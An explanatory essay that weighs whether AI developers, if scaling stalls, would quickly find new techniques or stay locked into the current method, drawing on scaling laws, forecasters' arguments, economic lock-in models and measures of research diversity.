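# Whether financial pressure will push AI developers to new techniques if scaling stalls

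## What the claim says and what it depends on

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computation, more data and larger models while keeping the method largely the same. The leading developers have relied on it for more than a decade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the dollar cost of training a leading system grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, the cost rises about 80-fold in five years. Such high costs raise the question of what developers would do if larger systems stopped getting better.

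Some forecasters expect that if scaling stalls, the interruption to AI progress will be short. Companies that have spent so much would be under financial pressure to keep advancing, so they would move money and staff to finding a better technique, and progress would resume. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a short version of this argument in response to the view that AI is nothing to worry about because it still needs some new idea. The essay argues that leading developers will not risk untried approaches while scaling works. If scaling stalls, it predicts "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it stopped.

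Other people think the same investment won't lead developers to new techniques. Some think it ties developers to the method they know, and others think a stall would drive investors away before anyone had found a replacement.

Shah and colleagues consider two objections separately. One is that the present approach "will hit a wall", meaning that progress slows to an indefinite crawl. The other is that a new approach will displace it. Either could happen alone, but the forecasters claim that hitting a wall would quickly cause a new approach to replace the present one, because of the money at stake.

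### Why each gain costs more than the last

The first and broadest stage of training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how badly it predicts with a number called the loss. According to Shah and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as computation, data and model size grow, and that the trend held across a millionfold range. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law.

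The curve is a power law. In its simplest form, loss = k × C^(−a), where C is the computation used and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. Multiplying C by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in spending cuts the loss by 10 per cent (a is then about 0.046), and that a $10 million model has a loss of 100. A $100 million model then has a loss of 90, a $1 billion model 81, and a $10 billion model about 73. The first 10 per cent cut costs an extra $90 million, the second $900 million, and the third $9 billion.

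In practice, the cost rises more slowly because developers also learn to use computation more efficiently. Ho and colleagues, whom Shah and colleagues cite, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. These efficiency gains count as part of scaling here because they leave the method largely unchanged.

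Scaling has had diminishing returns all along. Developers keep paying for it because each step has seemed worth more than it cost. A scaling law cannot predict whether that will continue, because it relates computation to loss, not to what customers will pay for a model with a lower loss.

### What counts as a stall

Here, a stall means a lasting fall in the capability gained per added dollar, to the point where spending more on the same method no longer pays. A rising price alone is not a stall. A stall could happen because extra computation adds less capability than the scaling law predicts. It could also happen while the scaling law still holds, if the next tenfold increase in computation cost more than anyone expected to earn back.

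Scaling depends on physical supply as well as developers' willingness to pay. On supply, Shah and colleagues rely on an analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, who examined limits on scaling from electricity, chips, data and the minimum time that a pass through a large network takes. Sevilla and colleagues found that a training run in 2030 with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) is technically feasible. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Shah and colleagues think developers' readiness to spend that much will depend largely on whether the models in between keep improving. One or two disappointing models could therefore make developers much less willing to spend, although a single disappointing model is not a stall. A halt that a developer calls for safety reasons is not a stall either, since scaling may still be producing better models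 when the work stops.

How much of the field has stalled also matters. Returns to pretraining might fall while other stages of training still improve. The 2024 slowdown in pretraining was at most a stall of this kind, and developers then moved to reasoning models. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A stall of deep learning as a whole would be far larger, because deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, underlies language models, image recognition and game-playing systems.

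People who say that AI needs a "new paradigm" often don't specify how large a change they mean. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm so broadly (more computation and data, learning and search, and steady algorithmic improvement) that a move from pretraining to reinforcement learning falls well within it. Their examples of departures from it are systems that hardly learn and emulations of human brains. The sceptics discussed in an Astral Codex Ten essay expect changes between these extremes. According to the essay, Yann LeCun expects deep learning to survive but language models to be replaced, while Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with other ideas.

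The claim that financial pressure will push developers to new techniques is easiest to believe if only one training stage stalls, because a developer can keep most of its chips, software and staff while it changes how it trains models. If deep learning itself stalled, much of that would lose its value. A quick recovery from a stall in one training stage is therefore weak evidence that developers would recover quickly from a stall in deep learning.

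### Five steps, each of which can fail

For financial pressure to end a stall, five things have to happen.

1. Returns to the present method fall. If they hold up, the pressure never arises, and developers carry on as before.
2. Alternatives become more attractive by comparison. They do not have to get better in themselves, but at least one has to look like a reasonable bet next to more of the same.
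3. Money remains available. Developers need revenue, reserves or willing investors at the moment when their main product has stopped improving.
4. Developers redirect the money. They could also cut costs, sell what they already have, or go on scaling in the hope that the bad results are temporary.
5. The search succeeds soon enough to matter. It has to turn up something that works at large scale before the money or the patience runs out.

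Falling returns from scaling don't automatically make the alternatives attractive. Shah and colleagues argue that developers have less reason to fund other approaches while the present paradigm delivers. Alternatives are riskier, foundational research takes longer to pay off, and a switch could strand equipment and skills that developers have already paid for. A stall weakens the argument from risk, since more scaling becomes risky too, but foundational research would still take as long and the equipment would still be as specialised. Shah and colleagues also note that even without a stall, as scaling requires more capital, the reward grows for any method that achieves the same capability more cheaply. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

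Nobody can tell a lasting fall in returns from a bad year while it is happening. Developers would have to use a few expensive, ambiguous training runs to decide whether to keep scaling or switch to new techniques.

Because the claim needs every step to hold, moderate confidence in each step means lower confidence in the whole. If scaling does stall, four steps remain. A forecaster who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have held, arrives at about 41 per cent for all four. At 95 per cent each, the figure is 81 per cent. (All of these percentages are invented.) Each estimate must assume that the earlier steps have held because the steps are not independent. For example, a visibly promising alternative would attract investors, making it more likely that money remained available.

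The claim could be false even if a new technique appeared. A university group might find one out of curiosity, or a developer might already have one partly developed when the stall began. Progress would then resume, but financial pressure would have done little to cause it.

### Budget and share

Two of the steps, whether the money stays and whether developers redirect it, fit into one identity:

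search spending = total budget × share spent on search

Search spending here means money for techniques other than the method a developer is now scaling. The identity is true by definition, for one company or for the whole industry. It helps show that a stall affects both factors at once, probably in opposite directions. The following numbers are invented.

| | Total budget per year | Share spent on search | Search spending per year |
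|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After the stall, moderate loss of funding | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| After the stall, severe loss of funding | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Break-even | 20 | 50% | 10 |

In the moderate case, developers lose more than half their money but still spend twice as much as before on the search for new techniques. In the severe case, they change their priorities by the same amount, but search spending falls. The break-even budget is the old search spending divided by the new share, which is 10 divided by 0.5, or 20. If developers changed course more slowly and raised the share only to 20 per cent, the break-even budget would be 50, and even the moderate loss of funding would reduce search spending.

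A stall could therefore focus developers on finding new techniques without speeding up the search. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the search would slow just because total investment collapsed, since search spending also depends on where the remaining money goes.

The identity can be extended to cover time, though it becomes less reliable. Suppose the missing technique takes 60 units of search spending to find. The search lasts six years at the old rate of 10 units a year, three years at 20, and eight years at 7.5. Real research does not convert money into discoveries at a fixed rate. Nobody knows in advance how much spending a discovery will require, and doubling the staff on a hard problem seldom halves the wait. Chips and researchers might also become cheaper after a stall, so that a smaller sum bought as much work. Still, the example shows why the amount of search a technique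 needs matters as much as the budget. A technique that needs only 5 units would be found within months at any of these rates.

### Late 2026: no general stall in sight

The most convenient single measure of the trend is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) stop being informative once the best models solve nearly every problem, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. The index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is assigned a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

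Epoch AI found that the best models improved on that scale by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives a linear trend of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Much of the recent pace therefore comes from a stage of training that developers hardly used in leading models before 2024. This stage could count as a continuation of the old method or as a new technique that rescued it, depending on how large a change a technique must involve to count as new. The gap between 14 and 6 does not measure how much pretraining has slowed, because developers also moved their effort to reasoning models.

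Newer scores show the same trend. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index, 16 points above GPT-5, released about a year earlier. Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that the upward trend "continues unabated". Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top of the index. Fable 5.2 also leads the separate Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Small differences between editions of Epoch's index deserve little weight because Epoch refits old scores as new results come in, and has also changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

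These figures bear only indirectly on whether scaling has stalled, because they measure capability per year and a stall is defined by capability per added dollar. A straight line on the index, with budgets multiplying every year, is roughly what a scaling law predicts, and it could continue for some time after the spending had stopped making commercial sense. Stewart also reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, but that is the cost of capability developers have already reached, so it doesn't show how much the next dollar buys at the frontier.

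Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what customers will pay for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch set for an employee. Still, a general stall ought to show up as a bend in these lines, and no bend has appeared so far.

The question is therefore how long a stall in scaling would delay more capable AI. In Astral Codex Ten's view, the delay would last months, and a forecaster could simply extend the present trend through it. If spending on the search for new techniques fell below its old level and the missing idea were a large one, the delay could last many years. The length of the delay also matters for safety planning. Shah and colleagues reason that if the present paradigm stalls, much of their technical work would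 lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses, because capabilities would barely advance. If a new paradigm takes over, they would have to reconsider their approach from the ground up. They would have very little time to do that if a stall led to a new paradigm within months.

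## The case that pressure will produce a new technique

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, predicts in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a stall would cause only a few months of confusion. For the sake of argument, he accepts sceptics' claim that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across intellectual work), but he disputes their conclusion that AGI must be far off. He argues that the timing depends on how much of the present method AGI's builders would have to replace.

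He lists the discoveries he regards as landmarks on the road to modern language models: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers, 1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models, 2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and reasoning models (2024). He treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and language models will share. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Most sceptics are therefore asking for a new branch that splits off around 2010 or 2017.

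Alexander thinks this history shows that new paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after an older method had stopped turning scale into results efficiently. If language models stop improving, he expects developers to find a replacement among the proposals they "already have lying around" and progress to resume at its old rate.

A new technique could be likely even if each proposal will probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have ten proposals, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. With twenty proposals it is 88 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because researchers who trained in the same field tend to share blind spots, and one missing ingredient could make many proposals fail together.

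Alexander also expects developers to adopt a new technique quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which developers have now done. If someone invented a new technique in 2030, any leading developer willing to bet on it could soon supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. He doesn't discuss whether the new technique would run well on the old equipment.

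### The Lindy's-law estimate

Alexander estimates the wait for the next major advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so his middle estimate is another nine years for an advance of that size, and sixteen years for one as large as deep learning.

The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the present moment could equally well fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. Let T be the years since the last advance and W the unknown number of years until the next. The share of the gap that has already passed, T/(T + W), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if that share is at least T/(T + t), so

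P(next advance within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

The chance reaches 25 per cent when t = T/3 and 50 per cent when t = T. For a transformer-sized advance, T is nine years, so the chance reaches 25 per cent in three years. For an advance like deep learning, T is sixteen years, so it takes a little over five. These results give Alexander's figures of a 25 per cent chance within three years and within five. Reaching 75 per cent takes 27 years for the smaller advance and 48 years for the larger.

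The table applies the formula from 2026. Alexander doesn't work out the row for reasoning models, but his method covers it.

| Size of the next advance | Years since the last one | Within 6 months | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 20% | 60% | 83% | 91% |
| Like the transformer (2017) | 9 | 5% | 25% | 53% | 69% |
| Like deep learning (2010) | 16 | 3% | 16% | 38% | 56% |

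These numbers support Alexander's immediate point, because a 25 per cent chance within three to five years is far too high for anyone to dismiss AGI as a distant problem. But they don't support his prediction of a few months of confusion. His formula gives a transformer-sized advance only about a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the next six months. His prediction has to rest on the proposals developers already have and their determination to test them, which the formula doesn't include.

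In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader complained that Alexander was making a statistical argument from a single observation. Another found it odd that the predicted wait grows as time passes. Someone who correctly predicted a revolution in eight years would, seven years later, have to predict a wait of about fifteen more, even though the revolution was only one year away. That reader conceded after someone else compared the situation to waiting for a rare item in a video game without knowing how rare it is. The longer the item fails to appear, the rarer it probably is, and the longer the player should expect to wait.

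The same reader still held the narrower view that forecasters know something about past intervals in AI and should use it. That is fair, but Alexander's list gives mixed guidance. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years, which might suggest that the next advance is almost due. But the recent entries are also smaller changes, which come more often than large ones. Deep learning came 43 years after the previous entry, the multi-layer perceptron. If those two advances are of similar size, a forecaster who expected equal gaps would put the next one of that size in 2053.

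The gaps also depend on which advances Alexander chose to include, and he drew up the list knowing which ones had proved important. It omits backpropagation, the procedure by which networks with many layers learn from their errors, which became widely known in 1986. Including it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. The transformer is on the list because of its later impact, but in 2017 its inventors presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. The next landmark may likewise have been published already without anyone recognising it. That would support Alexander's claim that proposals for new techniques already exist, but it would undermine his calculation from the gaps.

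The formula has no term for money, which is its biggest weakness on the question of financial pressure. It gives the same 25 per cent whether investment doubles or disappears. Alexander mentions resources only in an aside. He says discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but the number of researchers usually grows enough to compensate, and in AI it has grown at an unprecedented pace. He also expects AI systems to add to the workforce, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

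That aside can be used against his own argument, because a stall might shrink the workforce. Suppose the forecast counts research done instead of years elapsed. Suppose also that today's researchers could repeat all the work since 2017 in four years (an invented figure), because the field used to be much smaller. The chance of a transformer-sized advance then reaches 25 per cent after a third as much work again, which would take sixteen months at present staffing. If a stall cut the staff to a quarter of its present size, the same work would take more than five years.

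### The argument from time

People who expect a new technique often give reasons unrelated to financial pressure. One is that a lot can happen in ten or twenty years. Steven Byrnes (2023) makes this argument in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, although he believes that language models will never become "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world. He points out that AI was wildly different ten or twenty years ago, and he thinks another period of that length is more than enough time for researchers to invent, refine and scale techniques that hardly exist now.

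This argument is hard to dispute, and it does not depend on a crisis or anxious investors. It is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is generations away. But it is also compatible with a stall that lasts a decade, and it gives no reason to expect a short one.

Byrnes comes closer to the argument from money when he discusses proposals for a pause in training very large models. He guesses, without listing his reasons, that scaling and algorithmic progress currently trade off against each other, so restricting scaling would speed up the search for better algorithms. A pause differs from a stall, however, because investors can still believe that larger models will be profitable once training resumes. After a stall they have lost that belief, so developers may have less money to redirect to new techniques.

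He also thinks that, with better algorithms, transformative AI might need no more computation than GPT-4, and perhaps far less. To support this, he estimates that a human brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip. If he is right, a small group could find and test the missing technique, and a collapse in investment would harm the search less. Financial pressure on the largest developers would also matter less, since the discovery wouldn't have to come from them.

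In a note added in June 2026, Byrnes regrets having used the word "plateau". He observes that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet chess programs still aren't going to take over the world. Language models could likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that are essential for transformative AI. That would weaken the argument from financial pressure, because if customers kept paying for these improvements, developers would face no stall and would have little commercial reason to look for what was missing.

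### The argument from the field's record

Another reason for confidence is that researchers have overcome obstacles before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that people used to object that language models think in a single pass and can't carry out long chains of reasoning, but developers now use them to produce such chains. They say researchers can see the obstacles and are working to overcome them. They add that the field is good at inventing new architectures and approaches, so superintelligence could arrive soon even if language models never reach it.

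Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a fuller version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said that at every stage experts had argued that scaling would stop working. They had said that models would master syntax but never meaning, or that they would write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. By 2024 the worries were that developers would run out of data and that models couldn't reason. Each time, in his account, either researchers found a way around the problem or scaling itself solved it. He admitted that he was only extrapolating from the past.

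Amodei mixes two kinds of success, and only one helps predict what developers would do if scaling stalled. In some cases, such as writing coherent paragraphs, larger models overcame an obstacle critics had predicted, and developers didn't have to change their method. Those cases are evidence that scaling will last. The relevant cases are those where researchers had to find a way around a problem. Amodei mentions one kind, in which numerical stability problems sometimes made models appear to level off until researchers found the right fix. Those fixes were small compared with a new architecture.

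Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage Lockwood quotes, describes the underlying growth in AI's abilities as smooth and unyielding, whatever the public believed from month to month. If he is right, the recent record contains no lasting stall, so it can't show how well the field recovers from one. Researchers also overcame their obstacles in years when budgets were rising steeply.

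When Lex Fridman asked what could cause a slowdown, Amodei first named a shortage of data, which he would bet against. He said developers could have models generate training data, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, or they could use reasoning models. He said models might also stop improving for reasons nobody understands, and developers might then need a new architecture or a new way of training. In an earlier interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described a case in which developers use up all the available computation, find that it wasn't enough, and make slow progress afterwards. He thought this unlikely, but he didn't say that a new technique would speed up progress if it happened.

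### The argument from money

Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a stall itself increases the effort to replace a method. He describes the life of a technological paradigm as an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the paradigm matures. During the levelling off, he writes, "pressure begins to build for the next paradigm shift", and research money flows into creating a successor. In his account, each successor starts a new S-curve, and together the curves produce continued exponential growth.

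Kurzweil's main example is computing. Engineers in the 1950s made vacuum tubes smaller and smaller until they could shrink them no further. By then manufacturers were already selling portable transistor radios, and computer makers switched to transistors. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar kept rising through five paradigms, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

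Kurzweil and Alexander disagree about when the search for a new technique begins. Alexander expects developers to neglect alternatives until scaling fails. Kurzweil expects the research to start as soon as people can foresee the end of the old method, while it still earns money. He cites the work on three-dimensional molecular computing in 2005, when by his estimate conventional flat chips had at least ten good years left. Anyone who predicts a short interruption is safer relying on Kurzweil's version, because the search begins with budgets intact and has years to succeed. His version also sets a higher standard for a successor, since the transistor was a working product with paying customers rather than just a proposal.

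Pressure to replace conventional chips has produced only part of what Kurzweil predicted. In a talk published by Edge, he said that researchers had come to universally believe molecular computing was feasible, and that it would arrive well before conventional chips reached their limits. Manufacturers have learned to stack memory and other components in layers, as he predicted, but as of 2026 molecular computing has not replaced the silicon chips on which developers train AI systems. His argument also uses computing as an example because someone found a successor each time, so we can't use it to estimate how often the search fails.

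Kurzweil's theory also has an internal tension. He argues that as a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources and so improves even faster. That describes an AI boom quite well. But if success attracts money, a stall should drive some of it away, just when the pressure to find a new technique is supposed to be greatest.

A stall in scaling might make an alternative technique more valuable even if the technique itself had not improved. One Astral Codex Ten reader, commenting on Alexander's essay, discusses continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning from its work after release. The reader suggests that developers have little reason to build this into their largest models because they train a new one every couple of months, and a company that had let the old model learn on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. If scaling stalled, continual learning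 would become a much more attractive target. This reasoning is sound, because a model that accumulates experience is worth keeping once new versions are hardly better than old ones. Another reader, citing an article by Byrnes, replied that today's models can't acquire this ability through further training of the usual kind, and financial pressure wouldn't make that problem easier to solve, even though it would make a solution more valuable.

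Heads of AI companies have said similar things, usually in general terms. In November 2024, amid public debate about whether scaling had reached its limit, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2024) told the company's Ignite conference that scaling laws are empirical observations, not laws of physics. He welcomed the scepticism because he thought it would motivate innovation in model architectures, data and computer systems. This is Kurzweil's mechanism, except that the suspicion of a limit is enough to trigger it. Nadella was speaking at a product event, though, and offered no evidence that research had changed direction.

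Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, connects new techniques to competition. In an interview on the podcast 20VC (2026), he said that the returns from scaling were still very substantial but somewhat smaller than at the start. According to the transcript on Versolexis, he expected laboratories that can invent new algorithmic ideas to gain a growing advantage over the next few years. On this account, a modest fall in returns, short of a full stall, is enough to put pressure on developers if a rival might find something better first. But Hassabis has an interest in saying so, because he regards inventing such ideas as his own company's strength.

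### Usable ideas and lasting budgets

A stall could end within months only if developers already have ideas that are close to working. Alexander says they do but names none. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as large an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM, an earlier kind of network used in many language systems. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of Altman, points out in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman didn't claim to have found it. This matters for Alexander's timetable because, although developers can test an existing idea within months, nobody can say how long it takes to find a new one.

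Google DeepMind may be better placed. Hassabis told Big Technology that AGI would probably need one or two more big innovations, and that his company was pursuing these and scaling "with maximum force". He was sure that large models like today's would remain a key component of the final system. If he is right, the missing technique would be added to language models, and developers could keep much of what they have built. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry, in a conversation that Versolexis transcribed, that about half of DeepMind's effort goes to scaling and half to innovation.

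That division is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim that leading developers won't risk alternatives while scaling works, although Hassabis counts some improvements to the present method as innovation, so the share for new techniques must be smaller. The division also limits how much a stall could increase spending on the search for new techniques. A developer that spends 10 per cent of its budget on the search can in principle increase that tenfold without new money, while one that already spends 50 per cent can only double it. If the second developer's total budget fell by more than half, its search spending would fall even if it put the whole budget into the search. The developers with the most ideas may therefore gain the least from shifting money to the search.

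Developers' money also has to last longer than the search for a new technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need a year of disappointing models to accept that scaling has stalled, six months to find a technique that works in small tests, and nine months to train and release a large model with it. Alexander's few months of confusion would then be part of a 27-month period without a much better product to sell. Developers would have to pay for their data centres throughout, and customers might take even longer to start paying for the new system.

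Amodei worries about such a gap even if progress continues. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that extremely capable AI could be one or two years away, but that the trillions in revenue might take another one, two or conceivably five years. He warned that even a slightly wrong forecast could be "ruinous" for a developer that had built data centres based on it. A stall would delay the revenue further, while the developer still had to pay for its data centres.

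## The case that investment ties developers to the present method

A developer that must keep paying for its data centres has a reason to keep using them as it does now. Some critics of the argument from financial pressure expect this reason to outweigh the wish for something better. They think developers have put so much money, equipment and training into the present method that leaving it would be costly even if a better one existed, a situation economists call lock-in.

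*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) draws the idea from the work of Paul David and W. Brian Arthur. As a technology gains users, people invest in skills, equipment and compatible products for it. Those investments make the technology more attractive to the next user, who invests in turn. A lead that began partly by luck can therefore grow until rivals can't catch up. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Klinger and colleagues also mention nuclear power, where early military demand committed the industry to light-water reactors, a design less suitable for civilian use.

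Deep learning benefited from a similar loop. Many of its key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s. Klinger and colleagues attribute the change partly to graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and which happened to suit neural networks. Success then attracted money for more data and larger computers, which improved deep learning further.

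### Equipment developers already own

Shah and colleagues claim that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in capital and expertise over any rival that appears in the near future. Developers have committed to equipment well in advance, changing those commitments is expensive, and a new paradigm could not use the equipment as efficiently. To show how much money is involved, they note that NVIDIA, the largest supplier of chips for training leading models, had grown about 30-fold in five years.

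Developers have already bought this equipment, which matters more than how much they bought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's data centre costs 100 a year, of which 60 repays the loan for the chips and 40 goes on electricity and maintenance. A rival method gives the same results for 70 a year but needs different chips. A new company would choose the rival method, but the existing developer would keep its own, because it owes the 60 either way and would pay 130 in total if it switched. Switching would save it money only if the rival method cost less than 40.

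This tie has limits. When the old chips wear out, the developer again compares 100 with 70 and switches. Buildings and power connections keep most of their value whatever chips go inside. A new company doesn't face the problem, so one developer can be locked in without the whole industry being stuck. And there is no tie if the rival method runs well on the chips a developer already has.

### A workforce trained in one method

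The other half of the advantage is expertise. Universities and companies train people in the skills that the current paradigm rewards, and Shah and colleagues think those people are best placed to contribute new ideas within it. Their main evidence of demand for these skills is that Coursera's AI-related courses had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. This shows that many people want to learn the present method, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be for an experienced researcher to learn another.

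The growth of deep learning suggests that a research workforce can form quickly. Klinger and colleagues identified AI papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, where researchers share work before peer review, and found that 94 per cent had appeared after 2012. But the field grew that fast while it was attracting heavy investment and had a method that had already shown impressive results. A developer looking for a new method after a stall would have neither the same flow of investment nor a method with proven results.

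### Scaling as the safer investment

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to found the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described the appeal of scaling in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. With pretraining, he said, companies knew that combining more computation and more data in a larger network would produce a better model. Companies love this because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". Paying for research is harder, he said, because a manager can only tell researchers to come up with something.

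Commercial success strengthens this preference. Sutskever told Patel that large developers use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and that product features take up much of their researchers' time. Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies such as OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that many separate projects compete for that money. If he is right, a developer with a very large research budget may still have little to spend on any idea outside its main line of work.

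Shah and colleagues likewise expect continued progress to weaken the incentive to fund alternatives, although they concede that rising costs make cheaper methods more valuable. A method that halves the cost of a $1 billion training run saves $500 million. At the 2.4-fold annual growth in costs that they cite, the equivalent run two years later costs about $5.8 billion, and the same method saves $2.9 billion.

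Yet a developer can also cut costs by making its existing method more efficient. This carries less risk than switching to a new technique and needs no new equipment, so developers will tend to try it first. The rising cost of scaling becomes a strong reason to look for new techniques only when these efficiency improvements start to run out.

### Benefits that no single developer captures

Developers might neglect alternatives even if they all agreed that someone ought to work on them. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu (2011) in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology rather than preserve a second-best one, although society would benefit from having both. In a model by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus (2017), discoveries build on one another, and competing firms pursue the lines of research that pay soonest while neglecting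 others with larger long-term benefits.

A simple example shows the problem. Suppose that keeping an alternative technique alive costs a developer 10, and that the technique has a 10 per cent chance of replacing the present method. If it did, it would be worth 300 to the world. Rivals would copy it and customers would enjoy much of the benefit, so the developer would keep only 60. The expected benefit to the world is 30, three times the cost. The developer's own expected benefit is 6, so it doesn't fund the work. (These numbers are invented too.)

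The example assumes that rivals can copy the technique. A developer that kept it secret for a year or two might earn much more than 60, and secrecy has become common among leading developers. Secrecy would strengthen the incentive to look for alternatives, but it would also prevent other researchers from building on the discovery.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

If the theory is right about how strong these incentives are, researchers should have crowded into one method, and Sutskever thinks they did. He told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone started doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas "by quite a bit".

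François Chollet, who created ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test whether an AI system can solve unfamiliar problems, had made almost the same charge in June 2024. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed it for ending the open publication of leading research and for starting a rush into language models, which drew in resources that could have gone to other approaches. He said that perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

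Chollet gave no calculation for the lost years, and the figure depends on his belief that language models are a detour on the way to AGI. Part of his evidence was their poor performance on his puzzles, but that evidence is now out of date. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. His complaint about crowding could still be right, since researchers can neglect good alternatives to a method that works well.

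Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the crowding. They collected 1.84 million arXiv papers and picked out those on AI, starting with four categories for AI and machine learning, then adding papers from other fields that used unusually many of the terms typical of those categories. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together, to sort the vocabulary of the abstracts into 750 topics. They discarded 193 topics as too generic or too hard to interpret, and described each paper as a mixture of the rest.

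They then calculated diversity in several ways. Let pᵢ be topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ the distance between topics i and j, which is large if the two rarely appear in the same paper.

- Balance measures how evenly research is distributed over the topics. One version uses the Herfindahl index, Σpᵢ², which rises as research becomes more concentrated.
- The Rao-Stirling index, Σpᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics, also takes account of how far apart the topics are.
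- Weitzman's measure adds up distances between topics and ignores how much research each one attracts.

In a field with three topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others and each with a third of the research, the Herfindahl index is 0.33 and the Rao-Stirling index is 0.67. If one topic grows to 80 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the Herfindahl index rises to 0.66 and the Rao-Stirling index falls to 0.34. Both changes indicate a sharp narrowing. Weitzman's measure doesn't change, because all three topics still exist.

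Two measures of the diversity of AI research, balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. A third, Weitzman's measure, mostly rose earlier and then levelled off. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they selected the AI papers differently, used another topic model, or sampled the same number of papers from each year, though in some of these tests diversity declined towards the end. So the early deep learning boom broadened the field as researchers tried the method on new problems, and diversity levelled off about five years later.

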